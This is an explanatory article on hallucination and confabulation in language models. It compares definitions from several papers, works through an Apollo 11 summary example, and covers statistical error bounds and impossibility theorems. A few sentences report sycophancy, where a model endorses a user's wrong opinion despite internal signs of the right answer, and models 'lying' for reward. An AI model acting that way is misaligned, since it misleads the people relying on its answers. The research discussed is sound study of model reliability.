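# Confabulation and hallucination in language models: definitions, measurement, and whether zero is attainable

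## What counts as confabulation, and what a zero target could mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. The text is fluent whether or not it is true. An assistant may give a precise but wrong date when asked for a researcher's birthday, or add a finding that isn't in the report it was asked to summarise.

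Confabulation, more often called hallucination, is specific content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the reference. The reference is the document, known answer or other evidence used to check the content. Whether a system can be free of confabulation depends heavily on how it is defined, and researchers use different definitions.

### How a language model produces text

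A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product,

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

in which each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

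Developers train models to produce these probabilities in stages, as described in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). In pre-training, they fit the model to a very large body of text so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. The resulting base model can continue any text but has not been trained to answer requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the assistant to produce responses that a second model scores more highly. That second model is trained on people's preferences between responses.

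Most assistants sample, which means they draw each token at random according to the probabilities instead of always picking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. If token i has raw score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so a high T flattens the distribution. Huang and colleagues link higher temperatures to more hallucination, since rare tokens then come up more often. Lowering the temperature doesn't eliminate hallucination, because with T close to zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, even if the most likely answer is wrong.

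In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The model generated these dates by the same sampling procedure that produces correct dates for famous people, and no step in that procedure looks up a fact. Some systems add a search step that places retrieved pages in the prompt. This shifts the probabilities towards the content of those pages but does not guarantee that the model reproduces it correctly. A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

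### Checking text against a reference

To check a passage, an evaluator splits it into separate claims, chooses a reference, and labels each claim. A claim is grounded if the reference supports it, whether or not the reference is true. The choice of reference can determine whether an answer counts as an error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked about the address, the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this answer as an error because it departs from the passage, while one who works on general knowledge questions would mark it correct.

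Liu and colleagues argue that every test of this kind depends on three choices, usually unstated: what counts as the true state of affairs, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. Splitting the text into claims also requires judgement, because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and treating them as the same penalises honest hedging. A numerical hedge such as "70% likely" can be checked for calibration, meaning whether about 70% of such claims turn out to be true over many cases.

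### The competing definitions

The best-known definitions come from research on summaries, where the source document is an obvious reference. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark every stretch of a one-sentence news summary that the article did not support. A marked stretch was an intrinsic hallucination if it misused material from the article and an extrinsic hallucination if it added material from outside it.

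Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* but defined them differently. Intrinsic content contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic content. The two sets of definitions mostly agree. However, one system in the 2020 study produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that mentioned Khan only as a candidate. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as intrinsic because its terms all come from the article. But the article does not establish whether Khan had ever been mayor, so the phrase looks extrinsic under the later definition.

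Under either test, an extrinsic addition can be true. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition a factual hallucination and accept it where it improves the summary, and BBC journalists routinely added background that was missing from the article. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers remain wary because a reader cannot verify the addition from the source. This wariness was justified in 2020, when over 90% of the extrinsic additions in the Maynez study were wrong. It may be less justified for models with far more factual knowledge, and even in that study the pre-trained systems had the highest share of true additions. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, still uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" as Ji and colleagues do, and states explicitly that extrinsic content is often accurate. Kalai and colleagues instead define extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict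 the training data or external reality, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses the word in much the same way. A reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

General-purpose assistants often work without any source document, which led Huang and colleagues to a different division. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, or that building the Eiffel Tower drove a "Parisian tiger" to extinction. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context, or the model's own earlier statements. Examples include answering a question the model was supposed to translate, and correctly reaching 2x = 8 but then concluding that x = 3. *Can Language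 Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) and *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) still use this division, though the latter, a study of inconsistent answers, covers only factuality hallucinations.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations much more narrowly, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Detection methods can look for this variation by sampling answers to the same question repeatedly. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them. Other papers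 have adopted it, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

Defining confabulation as arbitrary error leaves out consistent errors, which can matter a great deal. Ganesh and colleagues gave two versions of one model a medical question about a pregnant patient and shuffled the order of the answer options. The first version switched between answers, while the second always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Only the first failure is arbitrary, but the second is arguably more dangerous for a user who double-checks by asking again.

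*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives one of the broader definitions of confabulation. It covers erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence, including output that diverges from the prompt or other input and output that contradicts earlier statements in the same context.

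Some recent definitions judge claims against the model's training data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data do not support. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, includes unsupported statements that happen to be true, arguing that a correct answer without support reflects a failure of reasoning. This approach suits experiments in which researchers control the training text, but it is of little use to anyone outside the company that trained a commercial model, because they cannot inspect the text. Kalai and colleagues prefer "plausible falsehoods", which ties the definition to truth, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) returns to information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable".

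The most ambitious recent proposal is the unified definition from Liu and colleagues, revised in June 2026. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the chosen reference and the rule for resolving conflicts. Claims that the reference leaves open are labeled "unknown" and do not count. The definition also covers software agents, so an agent that reports clicking a "Submit" button on a page without one has hallucinated. Liu and colleagues want to exclude cases where a model has signs of its own uncertainty but training has rewarded a confident answer anyway. However, their formal definition includes these cases because it considers only whether a claim is false. An evaluator who sees only the text could not exclude them anyway.

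### The dispute over the words

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without a corresponding stimulus. Ji and colleagues defend using the term for generated text because a hallucinated sentence, like a hallucinated voice, is hard to tell from the real thing. Critics object that a text generator doesn't perceive anything. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this difference but keep the term, as do Liu and colleagues, who consider it too entrenched to replace.

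Confabulation is a term from neurology and psychiatry for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive, often after memory loss. It is a closer comparison than hallucination, because plausible detail fills a gap in stored information and perception plays no part. NIST uses the term and notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. Ganesh and colleagues extend that complaint to "confabulation" and write "randomness" instead. Their word fits answers that vary but not stable errors, which they have to name separately. Farquhar and colleagues are less concerned, arguing that metaphors need care but that a widely adopted one usually reflects something real.

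Three philosophers, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued in 2024 for the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. They argue that language models produce convincing text with no concern for truth, and that the term "hallucination" misleads policymakers into thinking the machine has misperceived something. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the key passage from Frankfurt, in which a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs, while bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is trying to do and need not be false.

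Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, and that none of these metaphors helps anyone understand factual mistakes. If "bullshit" means indifference to truth, it also applies to a model's correct answers as much as to its wrong ones, so nobody can use it to count errors. Kalai and colleagues cite findings that a model's internal activations carry signals about whether its answer is accurate. These findings weaken the claim that models are indifferent to truth but do not refute it, because such signals need not govern what the model outputs.

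### Lies, reasoning errors and requested fiction

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to be believed. Confabulation requires neither the belief nor the aim. Huang and colleagues describe sycophancy, where a model trained on human approval endorses a user's wrong opinion even though its internal activations indicate the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues set aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Such cases are hard to distinguish from confabulation from the outside, because a grader who compares text with a reference will record the same error for both.

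An ordinary reasoning error is a wrong step from information the model already has, such as going from 2x = 8 to x = 3, and involves no invented fact. Some definitions of hallucination include such errors. Huang and colleagues include logical inconsistency, and Kalai and colleagues classify miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as intrinsic hallucination. Several assistants gave answers to that question ranging from 2 to 7. Tests that mark only final answers don't separate miscounting from invention, so their error totals don't measure invention alone.

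Fiction written on request is not confabulation, because the model does not present it as fact. Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended writing requires a model to invent. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats additions as acceptable, or even required, in creative work, provided they introduce no false facts about the world. A model that writes a short story about an imaginary surgeon is therefore not confabulating, but it would be if its covering note presented an invented medical journal as real.

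### One summary under each definition

Take a source note of three sentences, the last of which is wrong, since the crew came down in the Pacific:

> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. The crew splashed down in the Atlantic Ocean.

A model summarises it in five sentences:

1. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.
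2. Armstrong and Collins walked on the surface while Aldrin stayed in orbit.
3. A Saturn V rocket had launched the crew from Florida.
4. The astronauts brought back about 200 kilograms of lunar rock.
5. They splashed down in the Atlantic Ocean.

Sentence 1 is accurate and grounded. Sentence 2 contradicts the note. Sentence 3 is true but not in the note. Sentence 4 is not in the note either, and it is false because the real figure was about 22 kilograms. Sentence 5 faithfully copies the note's mistake. The Farquhar definition requires repeated runs, so suppose that the weight in sentence 4 changes on every run while the other sentences stay the same.

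| Definition | 2: contradiction | 3: true addition | 4: false addition | 5: copied falsehood | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | intrinsic | extrinsic, factual | extrinsic | no | 3 |
| Ji and colleagues | intrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic | no | 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | factuality and faithfulness | no | factuality | factuality | 3 |
| Kalai and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
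| Farquhar and colleagues | no, stable | no | yes | no | 1 |
| NIST | yes | yes, if an addition is a divergence | yes | yes | 4 |
| Liu and colleagues, note as reference | yes | unknown | unknown | no | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, world as reference | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |

The count for the same five sentences ranges from one to four. Even the counts of three are not comparable, because checking against the note flags sentence 3 but not sentence 5, while checking against the world flags sentence 5 but not sentence 3. Two of the counts depend on interpretation. The NIST count falls to three if "divergence" means only contradiction. The Liu count against the note rises from one to three if the evaluator declares the note a complete account of the mission, because the additions then arguably become false. A definition based on training data gives no count until someone has searched the training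 text.

The hallucination rate also depends on whether we count summaries or sentences. Maynez and colleagues call a whole summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support, so this summary would count as one failure out of one. Applying the same test to each sentence would give three failures out of five.

### Three readings of zero

A zero target is a requirement that a system confabulate never, or at a rate too small to matter. It has at least three readings:

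- (a) no confabulation on any possible input;
- (b) a rate below a stated bound on a stated kind of question;
- (c) no unsupported claim reaching the user unmarked within a restricted task.

Mathematicians have mostly studied reading (a). Cossio sets out a formal version in which a function f assigns a single correct output f(s) to every possible input s. A model h hallucinates with respect to f if, at every training stage i, there is some input s for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s). A single failure among infinitely many inputs is enough, even on an input that nobody will ever type. "I don't know" also counts as a failure wherever f(s) is something else, although an abstention asserts no specific fact and so is not a confabulation. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so it meets reading (a) despite being useless.

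Engineers normally specify reliability as in reading (b), which requires a denominator. Suppose a system receives N questions, answers C correctly and E wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is (C + E)/N. Its error rate is E/N. Its selective risk, which is Terven and colleagues' term for the share of its answers that are wrong, is E/(C + E). In their experiment on trivia questions, a trained answer selector had higher coverage than a simpler filter (30.9% versus 20.2%) and lower selective risk (14.5% versus 23.0%). Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives nearly the same error rate for both, about 4.5% of all questions for the selector and 4.6% for the filter. Both would meet a limit of 5% errors per question, but only the selector would meet a limit of 15% errors per answer. The target also has to specify the kind of question, because a bound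 established for one kind may not hold for others.

Reading (c) applies to a whole system, including any software or person that checks the model's draft before it reaches the user. The task fixes the reference in advance, for example the documents in one case file. The system may still include unsupported claims if it marks them as unverified. In the Apollo summary, it would have to remove or flag sentences 2, 3 and 4, but sentence 5 would pass. Meeting reading (c) therefore means fidelity to a source, and a user who needs the truth must also have reason to trust that source. As with the other two readings, a system can easily meet this one by answering nothing, so a claim to have met it is informative only if the system's coverage is also reported.

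The readings are logically separate. A proof that every model must fail on some input rules out (a) under the proof's formal definition of failure, but it leaves open whether a particular system can stay under one error in ten thousand on questions about a particular archive. Nor does a system's error-free record on that archive provide any evidence about (a).

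## Statistical theory: why models trained on text state falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues use a lower bound on the error rate of base models to explain why a model that learns to imitate mostly true text would invent birthdays. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors. Because the bound is on a rate, it is relevant to reading (b) of the zero target as well as reading (a).

### From writing answers to judging them

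The argument starts by dividing all plausible strings into valid outputs V and errors E. For confabulation, E contains every string with at least one plausible falsehood, and V includes "I don't know". The base model is a probability distribution over these strings, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. Strings in E have zero probability in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a simpler task that they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives one string and has to label it valid or erroneous. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors from E. Any language model can do this job: it accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test strings that the model misclassifies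 in this way, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output scores above the threshold and how often the training text does.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error above the threshold has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second kind is a valid string below the threshold. If such strings make up 30% of the training text, a model with δ near zero must also generate strings below the threshold about 30% of the time. Valid strings can account for very little of that output, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so nearly all of it consists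 of errors.

In an example with one person whose birthday the model has never seen, V contains the true date and "I don't know". If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, no date has a probability above 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the true one, and misclassifies half the test. Here δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

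Now suppose the model always gives the same wrong date, 3 July. Then δ rises to 1 and the bound falls below zero, even though every answer is wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" also has a δ of 1 if the training text always gives a date, but it makes no errors. A model must therefore be miscalibrated to avoid errors on such a question, though a miscalibrated model can still make them.

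### Why pre-training keeps δ small

Keeping δ small is a much weaker requirement than full calibration, because it involves only one probability threshold rather than every level of probability. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every string the same probability meets this requirement.

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to string x. Suppose strings above the threshold make up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the training text. Multiplying their probabilities by a factor s slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss as a function of s at s = 1. In this example, both are 0.1. If δ isn't zero, the model has not reached a minimum of the loss, and further training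 should shrink δ, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

The supporting evidence is indirect. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that the base model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, and that reinforcement learning made the match worse, but choosing among four letters is very different from writing free text. An auditor with access to both the training text and the model's output could estimate δ directly by comparing samples of each.

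### Facts that appear only once

The size of err_iiv depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can pick up from examples. Birthdays don't, and a million of them are no help with the next one. Kalai and colleagues treat such arbitrary facts as a lottery, in which chance picks one correct answer to each question from a list of possible answers, independently of all other questions. For any training method that sees N examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

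err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The term with N accounts for random variation in the training sample.

For birthdays, set |E| = 364, sr = 0.20 and δ = 0. The second term is then 0.5%, and the rest depends on N:

| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound on err | Error rate that a calibrated model can achieve |
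|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | at most 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | at most 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | at most 20.1% |

The lower bound rises with N because the sampling term shrinks, not because more data causes more errors. Below roughly 330,000 examples the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The last column comes from a matching result in the same theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions, while abstaining as often as the training text does. This learner is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to sr. A calibrated model therefore has to make about this many errors on arbitrary facts, but need not make more.

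The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, which can differ from the share of distinct facts that appear only once. If ten training examples consist of eight statements of Einstein's birthday and two obituaries giving the birthdays of two other people, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three birthdays appear only once. This difference is unclear in the informal version in the paper's introduction, that a model will err on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once.

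The use of singletons goes back to Alan Turing, who used them to estimate from a sample how likely the next observation is to be new. I. J. Good published Turing's estimate in 1953. If we remove one example at random from the training set, the chance that its fact appears nowhere in the rest equals the share of examples that were singletons. That share is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next fact is new, which statisticians call the missing mass.

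For a question in the missing mass, the trained model cannot depend on the answer, so we can treat the lottery as if it took place after training. Any classifier then misclassifies half of the Is-It-Valid test on average. Doubling that error rate and multiplying by the missing mass gives sr.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first connected Turing's estimate to confabulation. Its model assumed at most one fact per document and had no prompts or "I don't know" responses, both of which the 2025 paper added. Kalai and Vempala considered posts about who ate what for lunch, half of which may well appear only once in the training data. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it describes. They also considered titles of research articles, which tend to recur on CVs, institutional pages and indexes, so there is no statistical reason for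 a model to invent them. Models were still notorious for inventing titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

Unlike the singleton bound, the Is-It-Valid bound also covers subjects with a pattern that the model is too crude to represent. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of" because both end in "out of", so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues explain the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" similarly, since the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

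### What the theorem leaves out

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as showing that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues go further and say it is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a question-answer database combined with a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the stored answers are right, this system meets even reading (a), but only by giving up calibration and almost all coverage. The counterexample refutes the claim that every model must hallucinate, but it is weak evidence about whether a broad assistant could avoid doing so.

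Post-training can move a model away from calibration, so the bound doesn't determine the error rate of a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to a separate cause, grading that rewards guessing.

Retrieval also changes the problem, because the proof assumes the model has no information about the answers to unseen questions, and a system that reads the relevant obituary before answering does. Kalai and Vempala therefore regard a fact database as a sound remedy, even one built only from the training data. Retrieval is not a complete remedy, because a search may find nothing useful, and a retrieved page won't help a model count letters.

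Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show within the 2023 framework that giving up calibration is not enough on its own to eliminate false statements. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones, and assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Then, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, a model that innovates produces some false statements, regardless of its calibration. With a thousand truths and a million unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9%. In the same example, their bound on the rate of false statements implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's novel output is false. In this framework, a model can avoid errors entirely only by never going beyond its training data.

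A calculator, however, gets sums right that it has never stored, because rules determine the answers. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic and much of science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that under the original assumptions a model could discover almost nothing, whereas frontier models have recently contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a blowup construction for the Navier–Stokes equations.

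Their alternative adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not confirm or rule out. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, a model that explores the frontier should make one discovery for every falsehood, and if the chance is 90%, it should make nine. Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. So a developer who removes singletons to prevent confabulation may also lose some true and novel output, at least in fields where the unseen facts have structure.

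The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. People who already know Einstein's birthday may mostly ask about more obscure figures, in which case the error rate would be higher than the singleton rate suggests.

### Tests with controlled training data

Testing the bound requires knowing how often each fact appears in the training data, which outsiders don't know for commercial models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built their own training sets. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The training statements were film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year in that order. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and generated 10,000 more. Miao and Kearns raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by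 changing how often facts repeated, and the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

The direction of the relationship agrees with the theory. The slope of one half is also consistent with it, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not strictly test the inequality, and the coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data, so their results support the general relationship more strongly than the exact formula.

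They also tested the other half of the theory by deliberately miscalibrating models. In some bigram runs, the rate of false statements halved when they counted about 6% of the training examples twice, while the singleton rate stayed the same. They then fine-tuned four older transformer models on 10,000 synthetic biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. In T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

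The effect depended on the type of model. In the two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Most current assistants share GPT-2's general design, so the smaller figure probably applies better to them. Miao and Kearns tested only structured biographical facts, and they note that a model may favour the repeated facts in its free writing.

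Das and Srivastava repeated the bigram experiment and then trained similar models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output that judges rejected closely tracked the share that was new. But the judges decided whether each text read like a review, not whether it was true.

### Errors on facts that a model can recall

Under the singleton theorem, errors come from missing facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for errors where the facts were not missing. They chose pairs of scientists with similar careers, wrote a description that fitted both, and added a detail that ruled one out. The model had to name the other. Separate questions checked whether the model could state the deciding fact about each scientist. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on 2,925 of these items, running each model at two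 levels of reasoning effort without web search.

Given only the scientists' names, the models chose the wrong one on between 2.50% and 37.23% of items. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst made errors on 3.38% of items. Missing knowledge explains only part of the difference. At low effort, Claude correctly answered both check questions, which asked for the two facts directly, on 76.34% of items. It still chose the wrong scientist on 18.99% of those items, and these errors made up 60.66% of its total. Across the eight configurations, between 36% and 80% of errors occurred on items where the model answered both check questions correctly.

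Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to shortcuts, in which an association common in the training text, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, overrides a detail in the prompt. Their data rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that models prefer famous names. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of all items, but in at most 57.12% of any configuration's errors. They did not measure how often the relevant associations appear in training text, so the frequency explanation remains a hypothesis.

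These findings are consistent with the singleton bound, which sets only a minimum error rate for base models. But they limit what the bound can explain, because even a model trained many times on every fact could confabulate when it has to combine two of them. The test had no "I don't know" option, so the figures don't show how many of these errors such an option would have prevented. Gemini's low error rates are also hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped write the questions.

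### Is the cause structural?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that confabulation results from how transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, work, rather than from badly designed incentives. They say a transformer only continues patterns of text, with no representation of the world to check a statement against and no internal mechanism for withholding one. Where the training data are sparse, it produces text that fits the patterns. They conclude that changes to training or grading can alter how often this happens, but that only an external checker can remove the cause. As evidence, they report that their "Licensing Oracle", which compares each claim with a structured knowledge base and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails, prevented all false answers in their tests.

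They criticize the argument about grading, not the theorem about pre-training. They largely agree with Kalai and colleagues that errors in base models follow from fitting a model to text, whatever the incentives. Kalai and colleagues' result is broader, since it applies to any method of fitting a distribution. Miao and Kearns's bigram models, which contained no transformer, also produced false statements about films, so the transformer architecture cannot be the whole cause.

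The claim that a transformer cannot withhold an answer is weak, because a model can learn to produce "I don't know" like any other string. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this but reply that the model has no internal basis for choosing when to produce it, because its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is rather than knowledge. The GPT-4 plots are evidence against this, since the base model's probabilities did track its accuracy, at least on exam questions. The success of an external checker shows that one restricted design can avoid false answers where its knowledge base is correct and covers the question, but it doesn't show that nothing else could work.

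Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, make a stronger structural argument. They assume perfect training data and let the model treat everything it hasn't seen as false, so it only has to remember which statements it has seen. If the model's memory is limited and false statements vastly outnumber true ones, the best strategy under the usual training loss is to give the same high confidence to every true statement and a minority of false ones, and zero confidence to the other false ones. A confidence threshold cannot separate that minority from the facts. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on identifiers such as ISBNs.

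Their theorem also shows that a memory that accepts every true statement and a share ε of the false ones needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. An ε of 1% requires at least 6.6 bits, but because each unknown person has hundreds of possible birthdays, the memory would still accept three or four false dates per person. An ε of one in a million raises the minimum to 19.9 bits, and the memory would accept a false date for about one person in 2,700. As ε approaches zero, the minimum grows without limit.

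A rate of one in a million is feasible in principle, since 19.9 bits for each of a billion facts comes to about 2.5 gigabytes. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for random facts is far smaller than a model's size suggests, because training discourages pure memorisation and favours language and reasoning, which reduce the loss more. Additional fine-tuning on the facts can make more memory available for them. Retrieval avoids the constraint because it keeps the facts in an external store instead of in the model.

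## Impossibility theorems and what they leave open

The singleton-rate bound applies to models that imitate a body of text. Other theorems apply to any computer program, and writers often cite them as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Whether they rule out a target of zero depends on how zero is defined and on what each theorem assumes.

### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function h, a program that halts on every input string s and outputs h(s). Hallucination, as defined earlier under reading (a), means that at every stage of its training, h differs from the truth function f on at least one input.

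The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number the models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, number the inputs in the same way, and write every model's output in a table. If the outputs are numbers, the top corner might look like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| h₁ | 2 | **7** | 5 |
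| h₂ | 4 | 3 | **9** |
| f | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The bottom row is the diagonal with 1 added to each entry. Model h₀ is therefore wrong about s₀, h₁ about s₁, and so on down the infinite list. Each stage of a model's training has its own row, so further training doesn't prevent these errors. If a program can generate the list of models, another program can compute f. Xu and colleagues point out that such a list can include every existing language model, because they all run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length).

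A variation makes each model fail on infinitely many inputs. In this version, f(sᵢ) differs from every output that models h₀ to hᵢ give for sᵢ, so f(s₂) can be anything except 1, 5 and 9. Model hₖ is then wrong on sₖ and on every later input.

In both versions, the proof starts with the models and then constructs f to contradict them. For computable models in general, the theorem has the form "for every h there is an f", and Xu and colleagues note that f differs from one model to another. It would be a much stronger claim that every model errs on the same f. This is impossible for a computable f, because the program that computes f is itself a model under their definition, and it makes no errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) does prove that there is a single truth on which every computable model errs for infinitely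 many inputs, but that truth is necessarily uncomputable.

The theorem therefore rules out reading (a), no confabulation on any possible input, for a universal answerer, meaning one model that has to be right whatever the truth turns out to be. It does not apply to a fixed task, because the contents of an archive or the chemical symbols of the elements don't change in response to the model. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. This does not follow, since the proof supplies a truth function that each model gets wrong but gives no reason to think that this function describes the facts people ask about.

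The argument for impossibility is better for some fixed tasks that are too hard to compute. Listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet takes 2ⁿ entries, over a million for n = 20, so a polynomial-time model must fail once n is large enough. No program can correctly decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. But a failure on such a task need not be a confabulation. A system could answer "yes" only when it has a proof that an external checker accepts, and "I don't know" otherwise. The difficulty of the task would then reduce the number of questions it answers without causing it to state falsehoods.

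### How the theorem treats "I don't know"

The formal definition counts abstentions as failures, so if a diagonal entry is "I don't know", the construction changes it as it would any other answer, and the abstention counts as a hallucination.

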